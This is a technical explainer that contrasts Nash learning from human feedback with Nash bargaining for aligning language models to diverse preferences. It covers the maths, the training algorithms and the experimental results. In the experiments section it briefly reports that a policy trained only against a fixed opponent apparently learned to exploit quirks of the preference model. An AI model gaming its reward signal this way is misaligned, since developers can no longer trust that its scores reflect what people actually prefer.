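# Nash equilibrium preference learning and Nash bargaining: how to tell them apart and when to use each

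## Two ideas that carry Nash's name

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and Nash bargaining are two methods for deciding how a language model should behave when the people it serves want different things. Both are named after the mathematician John Nash, but they come from different parts of game theory, the mathematical study of how decision-makers with their own aims interact. They can lead to quite different models for the same people.

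A team that has to release one model to people who disagree could use either of two ideas named after Nash. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains the model toward a Nash equilibrium of human preferences, meaning a policy that no rival policy can beat in pairwise votes. The Nash bargaining solution is meant to identify the outcome that several parties with separate interests should agree on.

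The two methods can give very different answers. For example, someone asks a model for a dinner idea, and it can suggest lamb stew or lentil curry. Out of every 100 people, 60 prefer the stew and 40 the curry. A model that always suggests stew gets 60% of the votes against one that always suggests curry, and no model that sometimes suggests each dish beats it either, so NLHF in its pure form always suggests stew. Nash bargaining between the meat-eaters and the vegetarians, where both groups get nothing if they fail to agree, suggests each dish half the time.

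### From votes to a trained model

A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability for every possible response. A language model is a policy. Asked for a dinner idea, it might suggest stew 70% of the time and curry 30%. Developers commonly tune a policy with pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use comparisons because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training methods combine conflicting judgments.

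A preference model summarizes many such choices as a function P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers response y to response y'. In the dinner case, P(stew ≻ curry) is 0.6. It would be 0.6 if 60% of people always wanted stew, or if everybody wanted stew on six evenings out of ten. This kind of preference model cannot distinguish these cases, which matters when someone proposes treating the vegetarians as a group with its own claim.

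A reward model compresses further. It gives each response a single score r(y), and the usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Only the difference between two scores matters. It is zero for an even vote and ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, for a 60–40 vote.

Single scores put the responses in an order, but a public's majority preferences may not form one. If we add mushroom risotto to the menu and split the public into three equal groups, the first might rank stew over curry over risotto, the second curry over risotto over stew, and the third risotto over stew over curry. Two thirds then prefer stew to curry, two thirds prefer curry to risotto, and two thirds prefer risotto to stew. Although each person's ranking is consistent, the majority preferences form a cycle, so no three scores can reproduce those votes.

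Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and then trains the policy π to score well on it, with a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^{r(y)/β} and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model suggests the two dishes equally often and β is 1, the trained model suggests stew 60% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the public's preferences are the same, it suggests stew 98% of the time.

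In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) worry most about a case where two responses each please half the raters. A small estimation error gives one response a slightly higher score, and the optimised policy then produces almost nothing else. This problem and circular preferences are the main reasons for trying to do without reward scores.

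### Policies as players

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, like a rock-paper-scissors player who throws each sign a third of the time. A policy is a mixed strategy over responses, so these terms apply to it directly.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Two rock-paper-scissors players who each choose every move with equal probability are in equilibrium, because neither can raise its chance of winning while the other keeps doing so. Rock-paper-scissors is also a constant-sum game, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so one player gains only what the other loses. If that number is zero, the game is called zero-sum,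 but adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change which strategies are best.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, build such a game out of a preference model. Each of two players submits a policy. One receives P(π ≻ π'), the probability that its response wins the comparison, and the other receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Their target is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

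which is the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. Both players have the same policies to choose from, so neither can guarantee itself more than half the votes, and a theorem of 1928 puts exactly half within reach. The equilibrium policy therefore ties or beats everything. For the three dishes that go round in a circle, it suggests each a third of the time.

The players in this game are policies. People affect the game only through P, as anonymous voters, and no player represents the vegetarians' interests.

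### Parties and what they fall back on

In bargaining theory, the players are called parties, and each is a person or group whose interests count separately. A party's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for it. For example, a vegetarian might give curry a utility of 1 and stew a utility of 0. The disagreement point lists the utilities the parties receive if they don't reach an agreement.

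The Nash equilibrium and the Nash bargaining solution can give different outcomes for the same payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the player it exploits gets 0. Defecting gives a player one point more whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, with 1 each. Suppose instead that the two can sign a binding contract, with mutual defection as the fallback if they fail to. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the fallback, then has both cooperate for 3 each.

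So an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than an available agreement would, and in general games it often does. This cannot happen between the two policies in a preference game. Their payoffs sum to a constant, so they have no joint gain to bargain over. Anyone who proposes bargaining for a language model must therefore have other parties in mind, and should be able to name them.

The result depends on who counts as a party. With the same method and the same tastes, the dinner model suggests each dish half the time if the parties are two groups, but suggests stew 60% of the time if each of the hundred people is a party.

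The fallback, or disagreement point, matters just as much. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of game theory with reinforcement learning, treats it as the return each agent obtains if cooperation fails, and notes that designers must specify it but usually leave it implicit. If the vegetarians already have a recipe site worth 0.5 to them and the meat-eaters have nothing, bargaining raises curry from half the suggestions to three quarters. A team that doesn't specify a fallback is still using one, most likely zero.

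### How one name came to cover both

Work on equilibrium began before Nash, with John von Neumann's 1928 proof of the minimax theorem. He showed that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, if both players may randomise, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest the other can hold it to.

Nash's earliest result was his work on bargaining, published in 1950 as "The Bargaining Problem". Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that he wrote the paper as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, without knowing that game theory existed. The goods traded in its example are a bat, a ball, a toy and a knife, and Nash kept them even though colleagues and the journal's editor urged him to replace them.

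By then he was at Princeton and had defined the equilibrium. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) introduced it in two pages, and his *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) developed it in full, assuming that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. In 1953 he returned to bargaining with "Two-Person Cooperative Games", this time letting the parties choose the threats that determine their fallback if they fail to agree.

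John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash, sorted these four papers into two groups in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues record. Two papers concern non-cooperative games, in which players cannot commit themselves, and the equilibrium is the solution to these games. The other two concern cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements, and Nash proposed the bargaining solution for these. Harsanyi added that theorists at first developed the two branches almost as separate disciplines.

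Nash extended von Neumann's result to games with any finite number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero. The preference game needs neither extension, because it has two players with opposed payoffs. Munos and colleagues cite von Neumann's 1928 theorem to show that their policy is an equilibrium. The "Nash" in NLHF is correct, since a minimax solution of a zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium, but several other names were already in use.

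The oldest comes from voting theory. There the majority margin of y over y' is the share of voters who prefer y minus the share who prefer y', or 2P(y ≻ y') − 1 if nobody is indifferent. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over the alternatives whose expected margin against every alternative is at least zero. Doubling a payoff and subtracting one changes nobody's best strategy, so this is the preference game again. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and list later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. (Kreweras counted only who won each vote. The version that matches NLHF also counts by how much.)

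Machine learning researchers found it as well. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues studied systems that learn from choices between two options, such as two rankings of search results. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option in a head-to-head choice. Stew is a Condorcet winner when the only other dish is curry, but there is none in the three-dish circle. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues instead proposed a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, and called it a von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues train toward the same solution and call it a Minimax Winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses both "Nash equilibrium" and "von Neumann winner" for the NLHF target. Halpern and colleagues specify that NLHF matches the maximal lottery exactly for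 a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. Deployed versions add the penalty, which shifts the solution.

Had the 2023 work called its method "maximal lottery learning", far fewer people would take it for bargaining.

### Where the confusion comes from

People confuse the two ideas mainly because they share a name and both now appear in papers on RLHF. For instance, *S2T-RLHF* (2026) is about assigning credit within a response, and its preliminaries introduce Nash bargaining right after the standard reward objective. A reader who searches for "Nash" and "human feedback" will find it next to NLHF.

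The word "preference" means different things in the two methods. In NLHF, it is the share of votes one response gets against another. In bargaining, it is one party's utility over outcomes. Bargaining needs each party's utility separately, and averaged vote data can't supply that, however much of it there is.

Proponents of both methods also promise that their method will respect a diverse public. Munos and colleagues support this promise for equilibrium learning with an example population of three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose combined votes form a cycle over three responses. The reward-trained policy picks a single response, and a tiny shift in the sizes of the types can change which one it picks. The equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third, and these probabilities move smoothly as the sizes change. This is a real advantage, but it depends on the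 votes forming a cycle.

When preferences don't form a circle, the advantage mostly disappears. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, five sixths of the voters prefer option a to option b, and a is the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery always picks a, whereas granting a randomly drawn voter's first choice would give b a one-in-six chance. Swamy and colleagues write that, intuitively, their solution never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. This is not true in general, since 40 people in 100 get stew every time in the dinner case. Their solution doesn't guarantee this even in their own example of evenly split raters. At exactly 50–50, every policy is an equilibrium, including the one that always produces the same response. If an estimation error turns 50% into 50.1%, the pure equilibrium always produces the slightly favoured response, as an unpenalised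 reward maximiser would.

A policy may not reflect all the preferences recorded by its preference model, though the two are easy to confuse. Even if the model accurately records a 60–40 split, the equilibrium computed from it can ignore the 40% minority. Fairness claims about bargaining also need qualification. *S2T-RLHF* introduces the Nash solution as a fair and efficient division of joint gains, but the division is fair only relative to the parties and fallback that somebody chose.

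## Training a policy toward the equilibrium of a preference game

NLHF training has two stages. In the first, the only one that involves the public, a team fits a preference model P to people's comparisons. In the second, the team trains a language model against copies or variants of itself to find a policy that no other policy can beat under P.

### Learning the preference model

To build a preference model, Munos and colleagues prompted a language model with a text and two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. They converted one of the model's output numbers into a probability, then trained the model on 92,820 comparisons to give a higher probability to the summary the person had chosen. At 3 billion parameters, the preference model matched people's choices on about 78% of a held-out set of high-confidence comparisons, slightly more than the roughly 76% for a reward model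 of the same size.

A larger difference is how the two kinds of model depend on their training data. A reward score summarizes how a response does against the other responses in the data. In the three-dish circle, stew gets a high score if the data mostly compare it with curry, which it beats, and a low one if they mostly compare it with risotto, which it loses to. Munos and colleagues prove that scores depend on the mix of comparisons whenever Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce the votes. A preference model estimates the share of people who prefer stew to curry, and with enough data this estimate is the same however often the pair comes up. A team can therefore keep its preference model and add to it as the policy changes, although with limited data the model will still be less reliable for responses that annotators rarely saw.

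### Why the game is worth exactly one half

For a single prompt, the payoff to a policy π against a rival π' is the average vote over all pairs of responses they might produce:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

With many prompts, the payoff is averaged over them. Preferences are antisymmetric, meaning that P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), so the same holds for policies and P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π). If both players submit the same policy, then P(π ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π), so the payoff must be 1/2.

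Neither player can therefore guarantee itself more than 1/2, because the other can always submit the same policy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy does guarantee 1/2.

A policy π* that achieves this guarantee gets at least half the votes against every rival, so every rival gets at most half against it. If both players submit π*, each gets 1/2 and neither can do better by switching. One policy is therefore enough for both players, which saves a lot of memory when the policy is a large language model.

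This also gives a measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses the duality gap, which in this game is twice the amount by which the best possible rival's win rate exceeds 1/2. A model that always suggests curry loses 60–40 to one that always suggests stew, so its gap is 0.2. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium. It is hard to measure for a language model because finding the best rival is itself a training problem.

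### The penalty changes the answer

Practical versions usually keep the policy near the reference policy, partly because P is most accurate on the kind of responses that the reference model produces. Munos and colleagues add a penalty with weight τ to both players' payoffs:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

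Each player's payoff is reduced by a penalty for its own distance from the reference policy and increased by the other player's penalty, so the two payoffs still add up to one. This regularized game provably has exactly one equilibrium, even where the original game has many, such as when votes split evenly.

The formula for that equilibrium comes from the RLHF solution. If the opponent stays fixed at π', each response has a fixed win rate P(y ≻ π'), and the best reply multiplies its reference probability by e raised to that win rate divided by τ. This is RLHF with the win rate as the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself:

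$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$$

The policy now appears on both sides, because a response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same condition in terms of log-probabilities and identify it as the common target of several NLHF algorithms, including Nash-MD, MPO and EGPO, which are described below.

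The equation is easy to solve for stew and curry because stew's win rate against any mixture of the two dishes is 0.1 higher than curry's. If the reference model gives the two dishes equal probability and τ is 0.25, the odds of stew at the regularized equilibrium are e^{0.1/0.25}, or about 1.49 to 1, which is a probability of about 60%.

This mixture matches the 60–40 vote by coincidence, because of the chosen τ, and isn't a proportional compromise between the two groups. With the same τ, the policy would still suggest curry 12% of the time if everyone preferred stew. If the vote stayed at 60–40 but the reference model suggested stew only 20% of the time, the equilibrium would raise that to just 27%. With τ at 0.008, the value in the summarization experiments of Munos and colleagues, and an even reference, stew would get more than 99.99%. The mixture comes from the penalty and the reference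 model, so a minority can't rely on it.

The same penalty weight also restrains the policy less in RLHF than in NLHF. A 60–40 vote is a difference of about 0.41 in Bradley–Terry scores but only 0.1 in win rates. With a weight of 0.25, RLHF suggests stew about 84% of the time, against 60% for NLHF. After trying several values for each method, Munos and colleagues settled on 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for NLHF. If both methods were given the same weight, differences between their results would mostly reflect the penalty's unequal strength.

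Even when Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes perfectly, maximizing the average score and finding the equilibrium can lead to different policies if the choice of policy is restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, ln 9 and ln 2, where the policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second. Producing only the first two in that ratio gives the highest average score, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always producing the third. But the third is preferred to that mixture in 50 of 99 votes, so always producing it is the equilibrium. Without the restriction, both objectives would pick the second response. A strong penalty on the policy has a similar but less extreme effect.

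### One update and several ways to fit it

The fixed-point equation describes the equilibrium without saying how to reach it, and a language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to solve it directly. The training methods therefore approach it in rounds. Most of them build on multiplicative weights, a rule for learning in games that predates language models:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

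Here π_t is the policy after round t and η is the step size. Each round raises the probability of responses that do well against the current policy and lowers the probability of the rest. In the dinner case, with an even starting split and η = 10, each update multiplies the odds of stew by e^{10 × 0.1}, about 2.7. Without a penalty, stew's share rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and on toward 100%.

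Swamy and colleagues call their version self-play preference optimization (SPO). They prove that it needs only one model, whereas earlier work trained two against each other, which is often unstable and requires keeping both in memory. The second model is unnecessary because two copies that start out identical face mirror-image payoffs, so they make the same update and remain identical. In practice, the developer samples several responses from the current policy, has a preference model compare them in pairs, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their experiments were on simulated control tasks, not language models. When they combined sub-populations so that the preferences formed a cycle, SPO consistently found the mixed solution, whereas the reward-model approach always produced a policy with a single behavior.

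Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently chose the same name, and shortened it to SPPO to avoid confusion. Their aim was to avoid full reinforcement learning, which is difficult to keep stable on large language models. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights rule gives the amount by which each response's log-probability should change: η times its win rate, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant is a sum over all possible responses. SPPO replaces it with η/2, which is about right for small steps because the average win rate of a policy's responses against the policy itself is 1/2. The new policy then minimizes a squared error over responses y that the old one produced:

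$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

A response becomes more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer than half. The approximation is less accurate when steps are large. In the first dinner update at step size 10, the targets are 82% for stew and 30% for curry. No policy can meet both because they add up to more than 100%, and the least-squares compromise puts stew at 71% instead of the exact 73%.

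The squared loss treats each response separately. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the difference between a winner and a loser. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that such a loss can widen the gap without making the winner more likely, if the loser's probability falls faster than the winner's.

Later papers have modified SPPO. *S-SPPO (2026)* criticizes it for using the raw margin P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 regardless of how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are, and rescales the margin by that similarity. *RSPO (2025)* adds a separately weighted penalty, chosen by the developer, to a squared self-play loss. The penalty matters when comparing results because the basic SPPO loss keeps each policy close only to the previous one, so over many rounds the model can drift far from where it started.

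Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes the awkward constant by subtraction. It compares two responses to the same prompt, and the constant is the same for both. The policy then learns to match the difference between their win rates, using a cross-entropy loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe how far the practical version departs from this. In each round, a developer

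1. samples several responses per prompt from the current policy and adds a "gold" response from a stronger teacher model;
2. has a language model rate all of them, and keeps only pairs whose ratings are far apart, along with some pairs from earlier rounds;
3. trains the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, measuring changes from the current policy.

Exact DNO guarantees that each new policy wins at least half its comparisons with the previous one, but the practical version does not. There is also less reason to use a game with the practical version, because it builds pairs from a single rating per response, and such pairs cannot form a cycle even if the public's majority preferences do.

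### Why self-play can circle

Multiplicative weights converges directly to the equilibrium with two dishes, but not with three whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose training starts slightly off the even three-way split, with stew at 50% and the others at 25% each. With the step size still at 10, risotto reaches 70% after three updates because it beats stew. Curry, which beats risotto, reaches 88% after six updates, and stew is back in front with 83% after nine. Each update favors the dishes that do best against the current policy, but the sequence moves away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this movement but don't stop it.

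The average of the starting policy and the nine updated ones suggests stew 30% of the time, curry 42% and risotto 28%. The best rival gets only 52% of the votes against this average, compared with 61% against the last policy.

Averaging works because a rival that beats the average policy would also have done well against the policies used in training. In self-play the current policy faces itself, so it always gets exactly half the votes. If some fixed rival would get 55% against the average policy, it would also have got 55% on average against the policies in training, and the learner would have gained five points a round by playing it throughout. This missed gain is called regret. Some algorithms, such as multiplicative weights with suitably small steps, have average regret that shrinks to zero over time, and any rival's advantage over the average policy shrinks to zero with it. Swamy and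 colleagues prove their guarantee for SPO this way.

Developers, however, generally deploy the last policy (the last iterate) or another single checkpoint. To use the average of ten language models, they would have to store all ten and pick one at random for each response. Munos and colleagues tried a less demanding substitute called Nash-EMA, which uses a moving average of the model's parameters as the opponent. But averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their output probabilities, and Nash-EMA did worse than the paper's main method.

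Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the equilibrium when the model answers a prompt, without training it. They sample N responses from the base model, use a preference model to compare every pair, and solve the resulting N-by-N game exactly with a linear program or approximately with repeated updates. The policy is a list of N probabilities, so averaging over rounds adds almost no overhead. Across three datasets, both the exact and approximate versions improved substantially on the base model, and on summarization they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

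Their error bound is proportional to the preference model's error times a coverage factor, which is one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. That factor is extremely large for free-form text, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound is.

### Making the last policy settle

The penalty toward the reference policy helps to stop the circling. With the penalty included, the multiplicative-weights rule becomes

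$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

so every update also pulls the policy part of the way back to the reference. In the three-dish circle, with an even reference, τ at 0.25 and η at 4, two updates from the same starting point bring each dish to between 31% and 35%. The pull has to be strong enough relative to the step, however, and the policy settles at the regularized equilibrium. In this example that is the same as the true one only because the reference is even.

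Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) is meant to apply this update to a language model. According to Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, it uses a squared loss on pairs of responses and never needs to estimate each response's win rate separately. They also prove that INPO can be extremely slow. It samples from its current policy, so if the reference model almost never produces some important response, that response never reaches the preference model. In a worst case they construct, the number of samples needed grows roughly like e^{1/(4τ)}, which is under 3 for τ of 0.25 but about 40 trillion for 0.008. Ordinary prompts may need far fewer, but the problem is worst under the weak penalties that bring a policy close to the true equilibrium. Their remedy, ENPO, samples from rival policies chosen to expose poorly explored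 parts of the game.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent as well. It first forms a mixture of the current and reference policies,

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

and then improves on the mixture by playing against it:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$$

The only change from the previous rule is to compute win rates against the mixture instead of the current policy. With this change, the last policy itself provably converges to the regularized equilibrium. Its KL distance from the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)).

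That bound is weak at realistic settings. With τ at 0.008 and 10,000 updates, as in the paper's experiments, it allows a KL distance of about 12.5, which is too large to guarantee that the policy is close to the equilibrium. The bound also covers only a version that stores a separate probability for every response. The language-model version takes single gradient steps and mixes the two models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which differs from mixing whole responses.

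Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) uses a similar pull. It is named after magnetic mirror descent, in which every update is pulled toward a fixed policy called the magnet. If the magnet is the reference policy, training converges to the regularized equilibrium. Periodically moving the magnet to the current policy makes the result depend much less on where training began, because each new equilibrium is closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

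Extragradient methods, such as extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), instead make a trial update, measure win rates against the trial policy, then return to the starting point and make the real update using those win rates. In the three-dish example, the best rival gets 54.2% of the votes against the starting policy. One ordinary multiplicative-weights update at step size 10 raises this to 55.4%, while a single extragradient update lowers it to 52.5%. The trial step shows which dish is about to become easier to beat before the real update shifts the policy toward it. Horwitz and colleagues recommend extragradient for this reason, although it requires a second round of preference estimates per update.

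### What the experiments found

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained every model for 10,000 steps from the same supervised starting model. To compare two models, they had PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, choose the better summary in each of 2,000 pairs, which gave a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. They also varied how much of the starting model was mixed into the opponent, from 0, where the policy plays itself, to 1, where it plays only the fixed starting model.

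| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Mixing in a small amount of the reference model gave the best results. Training only against the fixed starting model gave the worst, and the resulting policy beat even the starting model less often than the others did (94% of the time, compared with 98% for pure self-play). Munos and colleagues suspect that this policy had learned to exploit quirks of the preference model.

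The 59.8% figure isn't evidence that NLHF is better than RLHF in general. It is the best result from several settings, and NLHF used a preference model while RLHF used a separately trained reward model. The RLHF model was also strong, winning 99% of comparisons against the starting model. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that either method is better.

Later experiments used chat models and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO on about 60,000 prompts, using a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters, and reached 28.53% against GPT-4 Turbo. They reached 38.77% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both results were more than 11 points above the starting models. They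 also report steady gains on other benchmarks, where repeated rounds of DPO tended to lower scores. In the same year, Rosset and colleagues brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 33% with DNO, using GPT-4 Turbo both to rate responses and to supply the gold responses.

These were strong results for small models in 2024, but it was unclear how much DNO's performance depended on one base model and one proprietary teacher. Tsai and colleagues re-implemented practical DNO from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They split the roughly 64,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, into three parts so that each round used new prompts. GPT-4o rated the responses, wrote the gold responses and judged the final evaluation. After three rounds, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral's rose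 from 6.8% to 18.4%. When larger open-weight models from the same families replaced GPT-4o as annotators, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%.

So the recipe carries over to other models, but it's unclear whether the gains come from seeking an equilibrium. When Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's gold responses, dropped the pairs from earlier rounds, or accepted only pairs in which the teacher won, the final score was 6 to 10 points lower than with the full procedure. Varying the number of responses sampled from the model itself from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. The preference game has no teacher, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to imitate GPT-4o. They didn't test this by training the same models directly on the teacher's answers.

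The evaluation has problems too. Every result comes from a single run in 2024, and GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. Tsai and colleagues cite later research showing that language-model judges favour models trained on data from a related model, most strongly when judge and teacher are the same. They also note that SimPO, a method that doesn't seek an equilibrium, brought a similar Llama model to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. That score isn't directly comparable with theirs, since the leaderboard uses a different judge and opponent, but it shows that large gains on this benchmark don't require a game-based method. Their own SPPO runs, which they tuned little, ended below the base model, and they draw no conclusion from them.

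In 2026, Nan and colleagues reported that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a practical version of ENPO gave consistent gains over the RLHF and NLHF methods they tested, using the same amount of compute. This result fits their argument that self-play alone explores too little.

All of these benchmark scores are average win rates against particular opponents. A high score doesn't show that a policy is near equilibrium, since an untested opponent might beat it easily, nor does it show which people prefer the new answers. Horwitz and colleagues similarly object that the training objective, an expected win rate, can't distinguish a response that some people love and others hate from one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, this improved safety win rates, including on types of harm held out from training,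 with no statistically significant loss in the ordinary win rate.

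## Training one policy by Nash bargaining among several parties

To train a policy by bargaining, a team needs information that NLHF ignores, namely which party each comparison came from. With that information, the team can proceed in four steps:

1. Name the parties and give each one a weight.
2. Learn a utility for each party from its own comparisons.
3. Fix the disagreement point.
4. Find the policy that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

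The first step is to decide whose interests count, which comparison data can't settle. The parties might be two groups of diners. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) gives the example of drone flights, where regulators care most about safety and operators about cost. The team can give every party the same weight or weight each group by its size, which for 60 meat-eaters and 40 vegetarians means weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the members of each group share the same tastes, weighting by size leads to the same policy as making every person a separate party.

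### The product of gains

Let u_m(π) be the utility of policy π to party m, averaged over prompts and over the responses the policy might give. If d_m is the party's fallback and w_m its weight, the bargaining solution is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\prod_m \big(u_m(\pi)-d_m\big)^{w_m}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_m w_m\log\big(u_m(\pi)-d_m\big)$$

where the search covers only policies that leave every party better off than its fallback. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to optimize, and doesn't change which policy comes out best.

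In the dinner case, a policy that suggests stew with probability p gives the meat-eaters a utility of p and the vegetarians 1 − p. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = d_1 + w_1\,(1-d_1-d_2)$$

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The meat-eaters get their fallback d₁ plus a share w₁ of whatever remains after both fallbacks. With zero fallbacks, stew's share of the suggestions is simply the meat-eaters' weight.

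Because of the logarithm, the objective counts percentage changes in a party's gain. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, call the solution proportionally fair, meaning that no switch to another available outcome would produce a positive average percentage change in the parties' gains. Suppose the two groups have equal weights and the policy suggests stew 60% of the time. Moving to an even split would raise the vegetarians' gain by 25% and lower the meat-eaters' by 17%, so 60% stew fails the test. Moving back would raise the meat-eaters' gain by 20% and lower the vegetarians' by 20%, so the even split passes.

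The solution exists and is unique if some policy makes every party better off and the set of attainable utilities is closed and convex. Convex means that any average of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. This holds when policies can randomize, since a policy can imitate one model half the time and another the rest of the time, but it generally doesn't hold when policies must always give the same response to a prompt.

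### Four axioms and what they rule out

Nash wrote down conditions, or axioms, that an agreement should meet and proved that, for two parties, only the outcome with the largest product of gains meets them all. Later work extended the result to more parties. Navon and colleagues list four axioms.

Pareto efficiency requires that no other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else. For example, it rules out a policy that sometimes recommends plain toast when neither group likes toast.

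Symmetry requires that the solution not depend on the order in which the team lists the parties. It rules out favouring a party for anything not reflected in its utilities and fallback, including its size. A team that uses unequal weights gives up this axiom, but its solution still meets the other three.

The third axiom is invariance to rescaling. The chosen policy must stay the same if the team multiplies one party's utilities by a positive number, or adds a constant to them and to the party's fallback. A party therefore can't get more by exaggerating. Suppose the vegetarians rate dinners from 0 to 10 and the meat-eaters from 0 to 1. A policy that maximizes the sum of the ratings always suggests curry, while the product of the gains is still largest at an even split. But the solution also ignores real differences in how strongly the parties feel. If stew made the vegetarians ill and curry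 only bored the meat-eaters, the split would still be even unless the team changed the weights or the fallbacks.

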